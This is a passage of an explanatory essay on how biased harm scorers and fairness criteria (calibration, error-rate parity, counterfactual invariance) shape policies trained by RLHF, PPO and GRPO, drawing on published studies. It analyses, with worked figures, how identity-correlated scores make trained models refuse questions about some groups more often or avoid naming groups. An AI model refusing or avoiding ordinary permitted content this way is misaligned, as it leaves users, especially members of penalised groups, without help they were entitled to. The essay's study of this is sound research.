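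The examples behind the table all had the same base rates, so developers cannot tell which graph is correct by counting labels in each group. Anthis and Veitch leave developers to choose a graph based on their knowledge of the data. Statistical methods can rule out some graphs, but they also require assumptions.

Writers' hostility raises a different difficulty. A person who dislikes gay people may both choose to write about them and fill the post with insults. Anthis and Veitch exclude this case, because they assume that nothing else in the graph causes identity. This is reasonable for a person's race, but not for the group that a writer decides to mention. Their reasoning about paths still gives an answer:

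identity mentioned ← writer's hostility → shared content → harm

Identity is related to harm only through the shared content, so an invariant scorer that uses all of this content is calibrated. Its error rates will usually differ between groups, but if people attack group A more often, this difference is not evidence that the scorer penalizes the group's name. Hellman's worry about compounding an injustice still applies, because harmless texts that resemble attacks may get high scores.

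The theorem assumes that the correlation between identity and harm is purely spurious, so it does not apply where the identity changes the harm, as in "That's so gay". The same dataset can also contain ordinary statements of identity, for which the assumption is plausible.

### How to tell the causes apart

To measure rater error, a developer can have people relabel the same texts with different information about identity. For text that mentions a group, one set of raters sees the original and another sees a neutral placeholder instead of the identity term. If the gap in harmful labels shrinks, the raters were responding to the identity. That response may be justified for an insult or a denial of genocide, so the test works best on sentences whose meaning does not depend on the group. Raters cannot ignore a dialect they can see, but the developer can tell some raters which dialect it is,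 as Sap, Card and colleagues did, or give them matched versions of the text.

The test does not need to be large. Detecting a fall from 42.5% to 33.1% with 80% probability takes about 430 independent ratings in each condition. Ratings of the same text or by the same person are not independent, so the actual number would be higher.

To detect selection, the developer needs a random sample from the original source, labelled in the same way as the dataset. If the gap between groups is much smaller there, the collection method created part of it. Two further comparisons separate the kinds of selection:

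- Under selection on the label, harmless A texts in the dataset resemble harmless A texts in the random sample, and harmful ones resemble harmful ones.
- Under selection on the text, A texts with the same content are harmful equally often in both.

If the gap remains in a random sample and when raters cannot see the identity, the most likely explanation is writers' hostility. This check needs far more labels than the test for rater error, because a random sample may contain few harmful texts about a small group. Sap, Card and colleagues had no measure of real differences in toxicity between dialects. They assumed that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and noted that testing this would require a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech.

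## How a score gap becomes a change in what the model writes

The best criterion depends partly on why harm labels and identity are correlated, and partly on how a difference in scores affects the policy. Calibration and error-rate parity compare averages over many texts, but training changes the probability of each response based on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt.

### The best policy for a given reward

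Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt x, this quantity is

Σ π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. To find the policy that maximizes it, multiply each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1:

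π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving this equation for r gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). With this in place of r, the reference model drops out of the first expression, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues build their training method on this result, which earlier researchers had derived.

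For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and β.

Suppose a prompt has two harmless answers, equally likely at first. One names group A and has a harm score of 0.13, and the other doesn't name it and scores 0.03. If the reward is minus the harm score, the reward gap is 0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds of the naming answer are multiplied by exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so its probability falls from 50% to 27%. At β = 0.05, its probability falls to 12%.

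These scores are close to the averages for harmless A texts and harmless B texts under the calibrated scorer with y = 0.7. More accurate scorers had smaller gaps, and the table shows how much those would matter:

| Gap in harm score | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 27% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.016 (as for y = 0.95) | 46% | 42% | 17% |
| 0.003 (as for y = 0.99) | 49% | 49% | 43% |

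If the reward gives the harm score a weight λ, only the ratio λ/β matters, so the last column also applies to β = 0.1 with λ = 10, the weight in the earlier examples. At that setting, even a scorer with y = 0.95 would remove most of the naming answers.

Helpfulness can offset the penalty. With λ = 1, a naming answer that is 0.1 points more helpful than the other stays at 50%. The drop also depends on the starting probability. A naming answer that begins at 90% falls only to 77% at β = 0.1. These figures describe the optimum that training moves toward, and training usually stops before the policy reaches it.

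### Which gaps cancel

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to one prompt multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the probabilities don't change. If every possible response to a question about Ramadan mentions Muslims, and this adds 0.1 to each response's harm score, the penalty doesn't change the best policy.

The penalty does affect the policy when mentioning the group is optional. A story about a wedding can have a gay couple, a straight couple, or a couple whose sexes aren't specified. If the harm score is higher for the gay couple, the policy will write about gay couples less often, even if it answers direct questions about gay people as before.

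A gap in average scores between prompts about different groups can also change how often the model refuses, because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" names no one and so avoids the penalty. Suppose the reference model refuses 5% of questions about group A and the same share about group B. Refusals have a harm score of 0, while answers score 0.13 for A and 0.03 for B. With β = 0.1 and no reward for helpfulness, the refusal rate rises to 16% for questions about A and 7% for questions about B.

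A constant also affects the policy if the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, as noted in the first section. It can also affect the policy through Dai and colleagues' weight λ, which rises while the policy's average harm score is above a limit. If the scorer adds a constant to the harm score of every response about Muslims, the average rises, λ increases, and the policy becomes more cautious on every prompt.

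Some training algorithms don't cancel constants exactly either. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a second model to predict the reward for responses to each prompt, and it reinforces responses that do better than predicted. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt can lead PPO to different updates, because the prediction model has to learn the constants first. Until it does, every response to a prompt with unusually low rewards scores below the prediction.

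This probably adds more noise than bias, because an error in the prediction that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change the average update, at least before PPO limits the size of its steps. Wu and colleagues describe the problem as a source of instability. Their algorithm avoids it by using only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

Other common algorithms also compare responses within a prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the prompt from each response's reward, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) normalizes rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. PPO is the only policy gradient algorithm in the textbook's comparison that needs a separate prediction model.

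A score gap between prompts is harmless only if it is the same for every response. A reward model might score a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a plain list higher when it names another. The average reward could be identical for both prompts, yet the policy would learn to answer them differently. Demir and colleagues found that identity affects the Skywork reward model's scores both by a constant amount and by an amount that depends on the response.

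### Small gaps can have large effects

GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model, subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The result A_i, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces response i. The subtraction removes any constant added to the scores of all responses to the prompt, and the division removes the scale of those scores.

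Suppose the policy writes 16 harmless responses. The eight that name group A each score 0.13, and the eight that don't each score 0.03. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the responses that name the group have an advantage of −1 and the others have an advantage of +1. If a better scorer narrows the gap, giving scores of 0.031 and 0.030, the advantages are still −1 and +1.

The gap matters less when the responses also differ in other ways. If one of the eight responses that don't name the group is clearly harmful and scores 0.9, the standard deviation rises to 0.20. The difference in advantage between the responses that name the group and the other harmless ones then falls from 2 to about 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies a small identity penalty most when every response is harmless and equally helpful.

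*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's stable policies also differ from the exponential form, partly because of the division and partly because GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. For groups of two responses, only the sign of the reward gap matters. In the example with two equally likely answers, the paper's conditions imply that the naming answer falls to about 5% at β = 0.1, compared with 27% under the exponential form. In very large groups, it falls to about 0.25%. Both GRPO figures are the same whether the harm gap is 0.1 or 0.001.

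Under GRPO, a smaller score gap need not mean a smaller effect, which weakens the argument that a more accurate scorer makes the conflict between fairness criteria unimportant. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving out the division. Vojnovic and Yun show that this restores the ordinary reward term, and that also using the usual KL penalty restores the exponential form.

### Average rewards across academic fields

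Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, define a fair reward model as one that gives equally good responses the same average reward in every group, even if the groups ask different questions. Their test groups the people being answered by academic field. For each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, they collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's own abstract.

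Average scores differed significantly across fields in all eight reward models, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences would be significant, but not all of these were small. The published test statistics imply that field accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores in the least affected model and 18% in the most affected.

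These differences do not necessarily affect a policy trained on the reward model. The test used only one response per prompt, so it cannot distinguish a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt from a preference between those responses. Suppose a reward model scores every economics abstract two points lower than every comparable physics abstract. It would fail the test badly, but the penalty would not change how well a policy trained on it writes economics abstracts. Conversely, a reward model could pass the test and still score vague economics abstracts above precise ones. Wu and colleagues also advise against directly comparing rewards for responses to different prompts, because of how preference models are trained.

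Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest. Their measure divides the largest difference between field averages by the model's average reward. The two models at the top of a standard benchmark do best, at 12% and 10%. The other six range from 40% to 263% in absolute terms, and one of them is at −112% because its average reward is negative. But the average reward of a preference model is arbitrary. If field averages run from 1 to 3 with a mean of 2, the measure is 100%. Adding 8 to every reward reduces it to 20% without changing any preference.

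Adding a constant to all rewards does not change the F-statistic, which compares the differences between fields with the variation within them. By this measure, the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, has the second-largest differences of the eight models. The link between quality and fairness therefore depends on the measure used.

Song and colleagues address a weakness of tests that swap identity terms, which assume that different groups ask the same questions. A test for effects on the policy could keep their prompts, add a second, worse abstract for each title, and compare how often and by how much the reward model prefers the better abstract in each field. Average rewards would still matter to a developer who uses raw scores across prompts, for example to select training data with a single cutoff.

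### Whether a fairer reward gives a fairer policy

Choi and colleagues present a theorem on how fairness carries over from a reward model to a policy. They compare an ordinary reward model with one that satisfies their fairness constraint, trained on the same data. If both then train a policy from the same reference model with the same β, the theorem states that

Δ(fair policy) ≤ Δ(ordinary policy) + ε

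where Δ is the largest gap between groups and ε is a small allowance for imperfect training of the reward model. If this were always true, a developer could check fairness in the reward model and rely on it in the policy.

The proof starts from the exponential form, in which a larger reward gap between two responses to the same prompt produces a larger gap in their probabilities. It then assumes the same holds for differences between groups, so that a reward model with a smaller group difference always gives a policy with a smaller group difference. This step can fail because the group differences are averages over many prompts.

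A small example shows how. Each group has three prompts with two answers each, the reference model finds both answers equally likely, and β is 0.2. A preference model gives the first answer a probability p of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so the trained policy chooses the first answer with probability

p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

The table compares two reward models that treat group B alike but group A differently.

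| | Preference probabilities | Average | Policy's probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, both models | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group A, first model | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Group A, second model | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 |

The first reward model is fairer than the second, with a gap between the groups of 0 rather than 0.01, but its policy is less fair, with a gap of 0.16 rather than 0.05. This happens because a low β makes the policy almost always write the response the reward model prefers, whether the preference is strong or mild. In group A, the first model's one strong preference balances two mild ones in the average, but the policy follows the mild ones almost as firmly as the strong one.

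In this setting, the problem disappears at β = 1, because the policy's probabilities then equal the preference probabilities. Choi and colleagues found the best trade-offs in their experiments at β between 0.03 and 0.1, where the distortion is stronger than in the example.

The example uses demographic parity, but their versions of equalized odds and counterfactual fairness also average over a group's prompts. Equalized odds leaves less room for such errors because it averages correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs separately, but it can still miss a gap. If one group has two correctly ranked pairs with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the other has two at 0.75, the averages match but the policy gap at β = 0.2 is 0.05.

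This example shows that a step in the proof fails, but the claim may still hold in some cases. The theorem concerns two reward models trained on the same data, whereas the preferences in the example are simply assumed. A fairness constraint on the reward model may often lead to a fairer policy, but a developer has to measure the policy's fairness to know whether it did.

Choi and colleagues also limit how much less fair a policy can become than its reference model:

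Δ(policy) ≤ Δ(reference model) + √(2 × KL)

This bound can fail when one group has few prompts and the developer averages the KL divergence over all prompts. In the example with two answers, the divergence is 0.11 when the naming answer falls from 50% to 27%. Suppose a tenth of the prompts are about group A and the answers to all of them change in this way, while the policy's answers to the other prompts stay the same. The average divergence is then 0.011, which gives a limit of 0.15 on how much the gap between groups can grow. But the gap can grow by 0.23, because the share of answers that name the group falls by 0.23 for A and doesn't change for the others. The bound holds if the developer calculates the divergence separately for each group's prompts and uses the largest value.

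### Training changes the texts being scored

A scorer that is calibrated at the start of training may not be calibrated at the end, because the policy's responses change.

Suppose 100 responses that mention group A each have a harm score of 0.2, and 80 are harmless and 20 are attacks. The score is calibrated. If the policy learns to write only the harmless kind, the responses still score 0.2. With λ = 10, the penalty still takes two points off the reward for each one, even though none is harmful.

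The harm score could not cause this change by itself, since it is the same for harmless mentions and attacks. For a single prompt, the exponential form multiplies the probability of every response with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio of harmless mentions to attacks stays at 4 to 1. But most rewards also include other terms, such as helpfulness. If harmless mentions score 0.3 points higher than attacks on helpfulness and β is 0.1, training multiplies the ratio by exp(3), or about 20. The ratio becomes 80 to 1, and a harm score of 0.2 now corresponds to a risk of 1.2%.

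The score can also become too low if the helpfulness model rates some attacks higher, perhaps because they are more vivid, and their share grows. Pooling prompts can change the mix even without a helpfulness score. For example, if the harmless mentions come from prompts that also have lower-scoring responses, while the attacks come from prompts where every response scores 0.2, training removes the harmless mentions and leaves the attacks.

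Error-rate parity can fail in a similar way. Suppose an open-ended prompt has only harmless responses, and half of the reference model's responses mention group A and half group B. All responses about B score 0.1. Of those about A, half use the word "LGBTQ" and score 0, and half use "gay" and score 0.2. The average is 0.1 for both groups, so the scorer is balanced. After training at β = 0.1 with λ = 1:

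| | Harm score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, "LGBTQ" | 0 | 25% | 53% |
| Group A, "gay" | 0.2 | 25% | 7% |
| Group B | 0.1 | 50% | 39% |

The policy now mentions group A more often than group B but has almost stopped using the word "gay". The average score is 0.024 for harmless responses about A and still 0.1 for those about B. An auditor who tested only the trained policy's responses would conclude that the scorer is biased against group B. Training has already suppressed the heavily penalized texts about group A, so few of them appear in the sample.

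An auditor should test the scorer on responses from both the reference model and the trained policy. Developers can also collect new labels and recalibrate the score during training, but they have to keep labeling new responses as the policy changes. Corrections based only on the trained policy's responses might do little to correct the scores of responses it has stopped writing.

Counterfactual invariance does not depend on how common a text is, so two texts that must get the same score still must when training makes one of them rare. But a developer can test only some pairs, and invariance on those may not hold for others. Garg and colleagues' methods worked much less well for identity terms outside the training list. Averaging a text's score with the scores of its identity-swapped versions avoids this problem for any text that the swap can handle.

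### What each criterion guarantees about the policy

A calibrated score can still lead the policy to avoid naming a group, but it lets us estimate how much harm this avoids. In the example with scores of 0.13 and 0.03, suppose that 13% of answers that name the group are harmful, and 3% of answers that don't. When the share of answers that name the group falls from 50% to 27%, the number of harmful answers per 100 falls from 8.0 to 5.7. The policy also writes 23 fewer answers that name the group, 20 of which would have been harmless. The estimate is only as accurate as the score's calibration on the prompt in question, and a score can be calibrated over a whole group but wrong on individual prompts, because the errors can cancel.

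Balance for harmless texts gives the groups the same average penalty, but training can still change the proportions in which the policy mentions them. When the reward is minus λ times the harm score, the share of responses that mention a group changes in proportion to the average of exp(−λS/β), not the average of S. In the table above, that average is 0.57 for group A and 0.37 for group B, although their average scores are the same. Equal averages of S are enough to preserve the proportions only if the scores vary little within each group compared with β/λ. A developer would also have to check the averages for each prompt, since training compares responses to the same prompt.

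Counterfactual invariance gives a more direct guarantee. If two responses to a prompt differ only in the identity they name and have the same total reward, training keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model. This requires the helpfulness score to be invariant too. It also preserves any bias in the reference model. Suppose 45% of the reference model's wedding stories have a straight couple, 5% have a gay couple, and 50% leave the couple's sex open. If naming either identity adds 0.1 to the harm score and β is 0.1, training changes the shares to 24%, 3% and 73%. The ratio of straight to gay couples is still 9 to 1, but the policy now mentions either identity about half as often.

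To prevent this, the scorer must also score harmless responses that name a group the same as equally good ones that don't. *ARC* (2026) defines a general condition of this kind for responses that follow different strategies. A reward model is δ-fair if its rewards for any two equally good responses to the same prompt differ by at most δ. The paper addresses biases such as length and style, but a developer could treat naming and not naming a group as two strategies.

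Under the exponential form, a tolerance of δ limits the change in the odds between two such responses to a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, an answer that names a group and starts at 50% cannot fall below 47.5%. Under GRPO with groups of two responses, the same tolerance guarantees almost nothing, because any gap has the full effect. Even a δ of zero protects only responses that are equally good, so someone still has to decide when naming a group changes the harm.

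## What training experiments and refusal audits show

In theory, a policy learns to avoid a group's name or dialect if text containing it gets harm scores that are too high. Experiments from 2021 found this pattern in language models that researchers had filtered or steered with toxicity classifiers. Later studies trained reward models under specific fairness criteria, or measured how reward training changes answers about different groups. None of these studies compares policies trained on safety reward models that differ only in whether they are calibrated, balanced or invariant, so the evidence on which criterion to choose is indirect.

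### Detoxified models in 2021

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The first was further training on non-toxic comments. The second and third steered the model as it generated text, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. All four relied on toxicity labels from the same online comment dataset that Borkan and colleagues used.

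Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Steering with the classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities. They also compared dialects while varying the strength of the other steering method. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

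Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on tweets in African American English, especially at staying on topic. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, which link the dialect and identity terms to toxicity, but they did not test this by retraining the models on corrected labels. Part of the decline probably comes from training the models on comments and testing them on tweets.

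Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind removed documents from a model's training data if Perspective scored them as toxic (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. Without filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Its predictions also worsened more for African American English than for white-aligned English. Of four ethnic groups, the model had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened those predictions the most.

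Perspective's scores are meant to be probabilities, so Welbl and colleagues also checked whether they still matched human judgments after detoxification. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the mismatch grew as detoxification became stronger. This is the loss of calibration described in the previous section. Detoxification removes much of the truly toxic text, so the classifier's mistakes make up a larger share of the text that still scores high.

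The word "gay" shows the same shift. It appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of those above 0.5. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With so few texts, the true share of clear false positives could be between about 21% and 46%, and a second reader might have classified the unclear ones differently.

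Automatic toxicity scores were also misleading about dialect. For 22% of tweets in African American English, at least one of the filtered model's 25 continuations scored as toxic, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found very little toxicity in either set of continuations (averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) and no clear difference between them.

Prediction tests can also miss severe bias. Suppose a filter rejects some of a model's outputs and has the model generate replacements, but accepts any given text with probability at least ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that this raises the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that let through only one in 100 million texts about women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.18 per token. The model would almost never produce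 a text about women, yet a prediction test could show only a small change. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore not evidence of fairness, though a large gap is still evidence of bias.

Both studies show that a classifier's bias can reach the model, but through filtering and steering. Neither trained a policy on a reward.

### Reward models trained under three criteria

In February 2026, Choi and colleagues published FARO, which adds a fairness constraint to reward model training. They trained separate versions for demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. They use "counterfactual fairness" to mean parity among people who share a permitted attribute, not invariance to swapped identity terms.

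The training data came from PRISM, a preference dataset that records each participant's demographic traits. Choi and colleagues tested the reward models in two ways. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the reward model scored each possible answer, and the highest-scoring one counted as its choice. Some questions are ambiguous. They give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown", and the bias score measures how far the wrong answers follow stereotypes. On HolisticBias, a set of prompts about many identities, a language model wrote ten responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. A separate classifier rated toxicity, and the table gives the toxicity of the picked responses divided by that of ordinary responses. Lower is better in every row.

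| | Gemma-2-2B | Phi-3-Mini | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias on ambiguous questions** | | | |
| Original model | 14.73 | 11.91 | 11.44 |
| Demographic parity | 6.81 | 9.15 | 9.11 |
| Equalized odds | 12.96 | 10.86 | 10.87 |
| "Counterfactual fairness" | 10.55 | 9.01 | 8.04 |
| **Toxicity ratio** | | | |
| Original model | 0.712 | 1.007 | 0.945 |
| Demographic parity | 0.462 | 0.947 | 0.906 |
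| Equalized odds | 0.193 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| "Counterfactual fairness" | 0.356 | 0.995 | 0.935 |

On Gemma, demographic parity reduced stereotyping the most and equalized odds reduced toxicity the most. Gemma's accuracy on ambiguous questions hardly changed, so it guessed about as often as before, but its guesses followed stereotypes less. On Phi-3 and Qwen, the "counterfactual fairness" version had the least stereotyping instead, and the toxicity ratios differ too little across criteria to rank them. Equalized odds reduced stereotyping the least on all three models.

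The comparison is with the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from learning human preferences, regardless of the fairness criterion. In training, the constraints equalize how well the reward model predicts the preferences of different groups of raters, but the tests, BBQ and HolisticBias, concern groups mentioned in the text. It is unclear why equalizing predictions across groups of raters should improve results on these tests.

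The toxicity results depend on the classifier that rated the responses. If the classifier overestimates the toxicity of identity terms, as older classifiers did, a reward model could get a low ratio by picking responses that avoid those terms.

Choi and colleagues did not impose calibration as a constraint, but they measured it in their separate experiment on US employment records. The calibration error was 0.115 for the ordinary model, 0.105 for both the demographic parity and "counterfactual fairness" versions, and 0.114 for equalized odds. The constraints therefore did not worsen calibration over the whole population. However, the impossibility theorem concerns calibration within each group, which these pooled figures do not measure.

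The employment experiment also shows that meeting one criterion does not necessarily help with another. The demographic parity version cut the gap in average predictions from 0.037 to 0.007, but its equalized odds gap was 0.111, almost the same as the ordinary model's 0.112.

In the language model tests, the reward model only ranked ten responses so that the best could be selected. This can favour some kinds of response the model already writes, but it does not change the model. Training a policy for hundreds of steps can exploit a reward much further. The results therefore do not test Choi and colleagues' theorem that fairness carries over from the reward model to the policy.

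(GUARD, another method that applies fairness to safety rewards, equalizes scores across categories of harm, so it does not address differences between identity groups.)

### What ordinary reward training does

Demir and colleagues did train policies, in a study from October 2026. They wrote prompts in two versions that differ only in whether they describe someone as Black or white, or as female or male. Then they sorted the pairs by whether the difference should affect the answer:

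| Type of pair | Number | What a good model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | gives both versions equivalent answers | cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | uses the demographic information | notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | may do either | advice before a blind date |

A language model assigned the labels using the policy mentioned earlier, under which a pair counts as dependent if, for example, the attribute changes a health risk. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these categories depend on contestable value judgments.

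Before training, they tested their reward model, Skywork, for bias by taking responses that contained no demographic words and scoring each one under both versions of its prompt. The same response scored 0.243 points higher on average under the white version than the Black version, and 0.236 points higher under the male version than the female version.

The size of the difference depended on which version the response had been written for:

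| | Written for the white or male version | Written for the Black or female version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra score under the white prompt | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Extra score under the male prompt | 0.379 | 0.088 |

These figures combine two effects. Every response scores about 0.24 points higher under a white or male prompt. Each response also scores higher under the version of the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The first effect is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in training, as the previous section explained.

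The bonus does not cancel, because switching from the female prompt to the male prompt shifts the reward gap between a response written for the male prompt and one written for the female prompt by 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.29 points in favour of the first. Training therefore rewards the policy for answering men and women differently, even when the request is the same. An audit that compared only average scores would have found the larger, harmless effect and could have missed the smaller one that changes the policy.

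Demir and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that never refer to a person, to minimize its demographic bias. They then trained this policy with GRPO for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, with 16 responses to each prompt and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

Ordinary training improved the answers but made the treatment of groups less equal. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gaps between groups grew. Accuracy fell on questions where the correct answer is to treat groups alike. Three language models also scored open-ended answers on whether the substance, tone and assumed ability of the person would stay the same if the person's identity group were swapped, and on whether the answer commented on identity without being asked. Scores fell on all four measures.

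After ordinary training, the policy was more accurate and less biased on BBQ, the benchmark that Choi and colleagues relied on, but its open-ended answers got worse on every measure of equal treatment. Improvements on BBQ are therefore weak evidence about what a model will write.

The judges' ratings are noisy. All three gave the same score 81% of the time on invariant prompts, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 (where 1 is perfect). Each judge also saw only one answer and had to imagine the other. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but would not remove a bias that all three judges share.

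### Matching rewards across a pair

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The simplest penalizes differences between the policy's next-word probabilities under the two versions of a prompt. It worked well on yes-or-no questions, but the answers to the two versions diverged as they got longer. One policy trained this way answered a white user's question about how to save money by stating that race had no bearing on the goal, but referred a Black user to Black-led banks, charities and churches.

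The second remedy, the paired reward described earlier, averages a response's scores under both versions but does not penalize a gap between them. In the paper's example, a response that scores 10 under one version and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats a response that scores 5 under both.

The third compares the average reward of the responses to each version. But raw scores aren't comparable across different prompts, so the 0.24-point shift would look like a difference in the responses.

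The most successful remedy, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, makes the comparison under a single prompt. For a pair about a woman and a man, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a set of responses to each version.
2. A program rewrites the responses to the male version so that they refer to a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets under the female version of the prompt.
4. If one set has a higher average, training adjusts the rewards to bring the averages together.
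5. The same steps then run in the other direction, under the male version.

With x and x′ for the two versions, y and y′ for the responses to them, and τ for the rewriting, the method minimizes

½ × (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ × (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Each bracket compares scores under one prompt, so any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt drops out.

If responses to the female version average 6.0 under their own prompt and the rewritten responses to the male version average 5.4, the gap is 0.6. A factor of 0.1 sets the strength of the correction. A response to the female version that scores 7.0 is 1 point above its group's average, so it loses 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 from its reward. A rewritten response that scores 6.4 is also 1 point above its group's average, so the original response it came from gains 0.06. The comparison under the male version produces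 a similar adjustment. Doubling the factor shrank the gaps on DiscrimEval further but lowered both answer quality and the judges' scores.

This method scored best with the judges and kept most of the gain in quality. Bias still grew, but more slowly. By the end of training, responses written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than rewritten responses from the other group, up from a gap close to zero at the start. The remaining failures were mostly unrequested comments on identity rather than differences in the advice.

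The method compares averages, so it shares a weakness with group criteria. If the policy gives women warm answers and men detailed ones, and the reward model scores both equally, the averages match and nothing changes. The simple rewriting program also leaves names unchanged, so it cannot remove a cue like "Lakisha".

Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture that included dependent pairs, applying the correction only to the invariant ones. The judges found that answers to dependent prompts stayed about as appropriate as before training, whereas ordinary training made them worse. But the DiscrimEval gap ended as large as under ordinary training. The policy also gave fewer correct answers to benchmark questions that require treating groups differently, so it had only partly learned when identity matters.

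### Constraining the policy instead of the reward

These results support imposing fairness directly on the policy instead of requiring the reward model to satisfy a fairness criterion. People read the policy's answers and never see the reward model's scores. A reward model can fail a fairness test because of a constant in its scores that has no effect on the policy, or pass one and still reward unequal answers. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, changing only how training used the scores made the policy fairer, with no change to the reward model.

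For some training methods, there is no separate reward model to constrain. In Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization, the policy learns from pairs of responses without one. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend FARO to this case by treating β × log(π/π_ref) as the reward. For each group i, they calculate

q_i = average of σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

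where y_w is the response that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The loss then includes a penalty when q_i differs between groups. They report no experiments with this version.

Because the formula uses ratios, the constraint limits only the bias that training adds, not bias already in the reference model. If training has not changed the policy, every ratio is 1, both logarithms are 0 and q_i is 0.5 for every group, so the constraint is met perfectly however biased the reference model is.

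Developers who constrain the policy must still choose between fairness criteria. Demir and colleagues' objective is a form of counterfactual invariance, so someone must decide which pairs of prompts deserve equivalent answers, and their labels cover only two races and two genders. The objective also relies on the reward model to judge whether two answers are equally good. Because their prompts already name the identity, the experiment can't show whether a policy avoids mentioning a group when the prompt doesn't name one, for example by leaving gay couples out of wedding stories.

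Developers can also reuse a fair reward model to train several policies, rank responses or select data, whereas they have to reapply a constraint on the policy in every training run. The two approaches are compatible. Demir and colleagues plan to develop reward models that ignore irrelevant demographic cues. Neither they nor Choi and colleagues compared a corrected reward with a corrected policy objective, so it isn't known which works better for the same effort.

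### Refusals and the group a prompt names

Audits of finished models show how they respond to users, including in commercial systems whose reward models are secret. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, and filled them in with the names of 41 groups. They sent the requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B.

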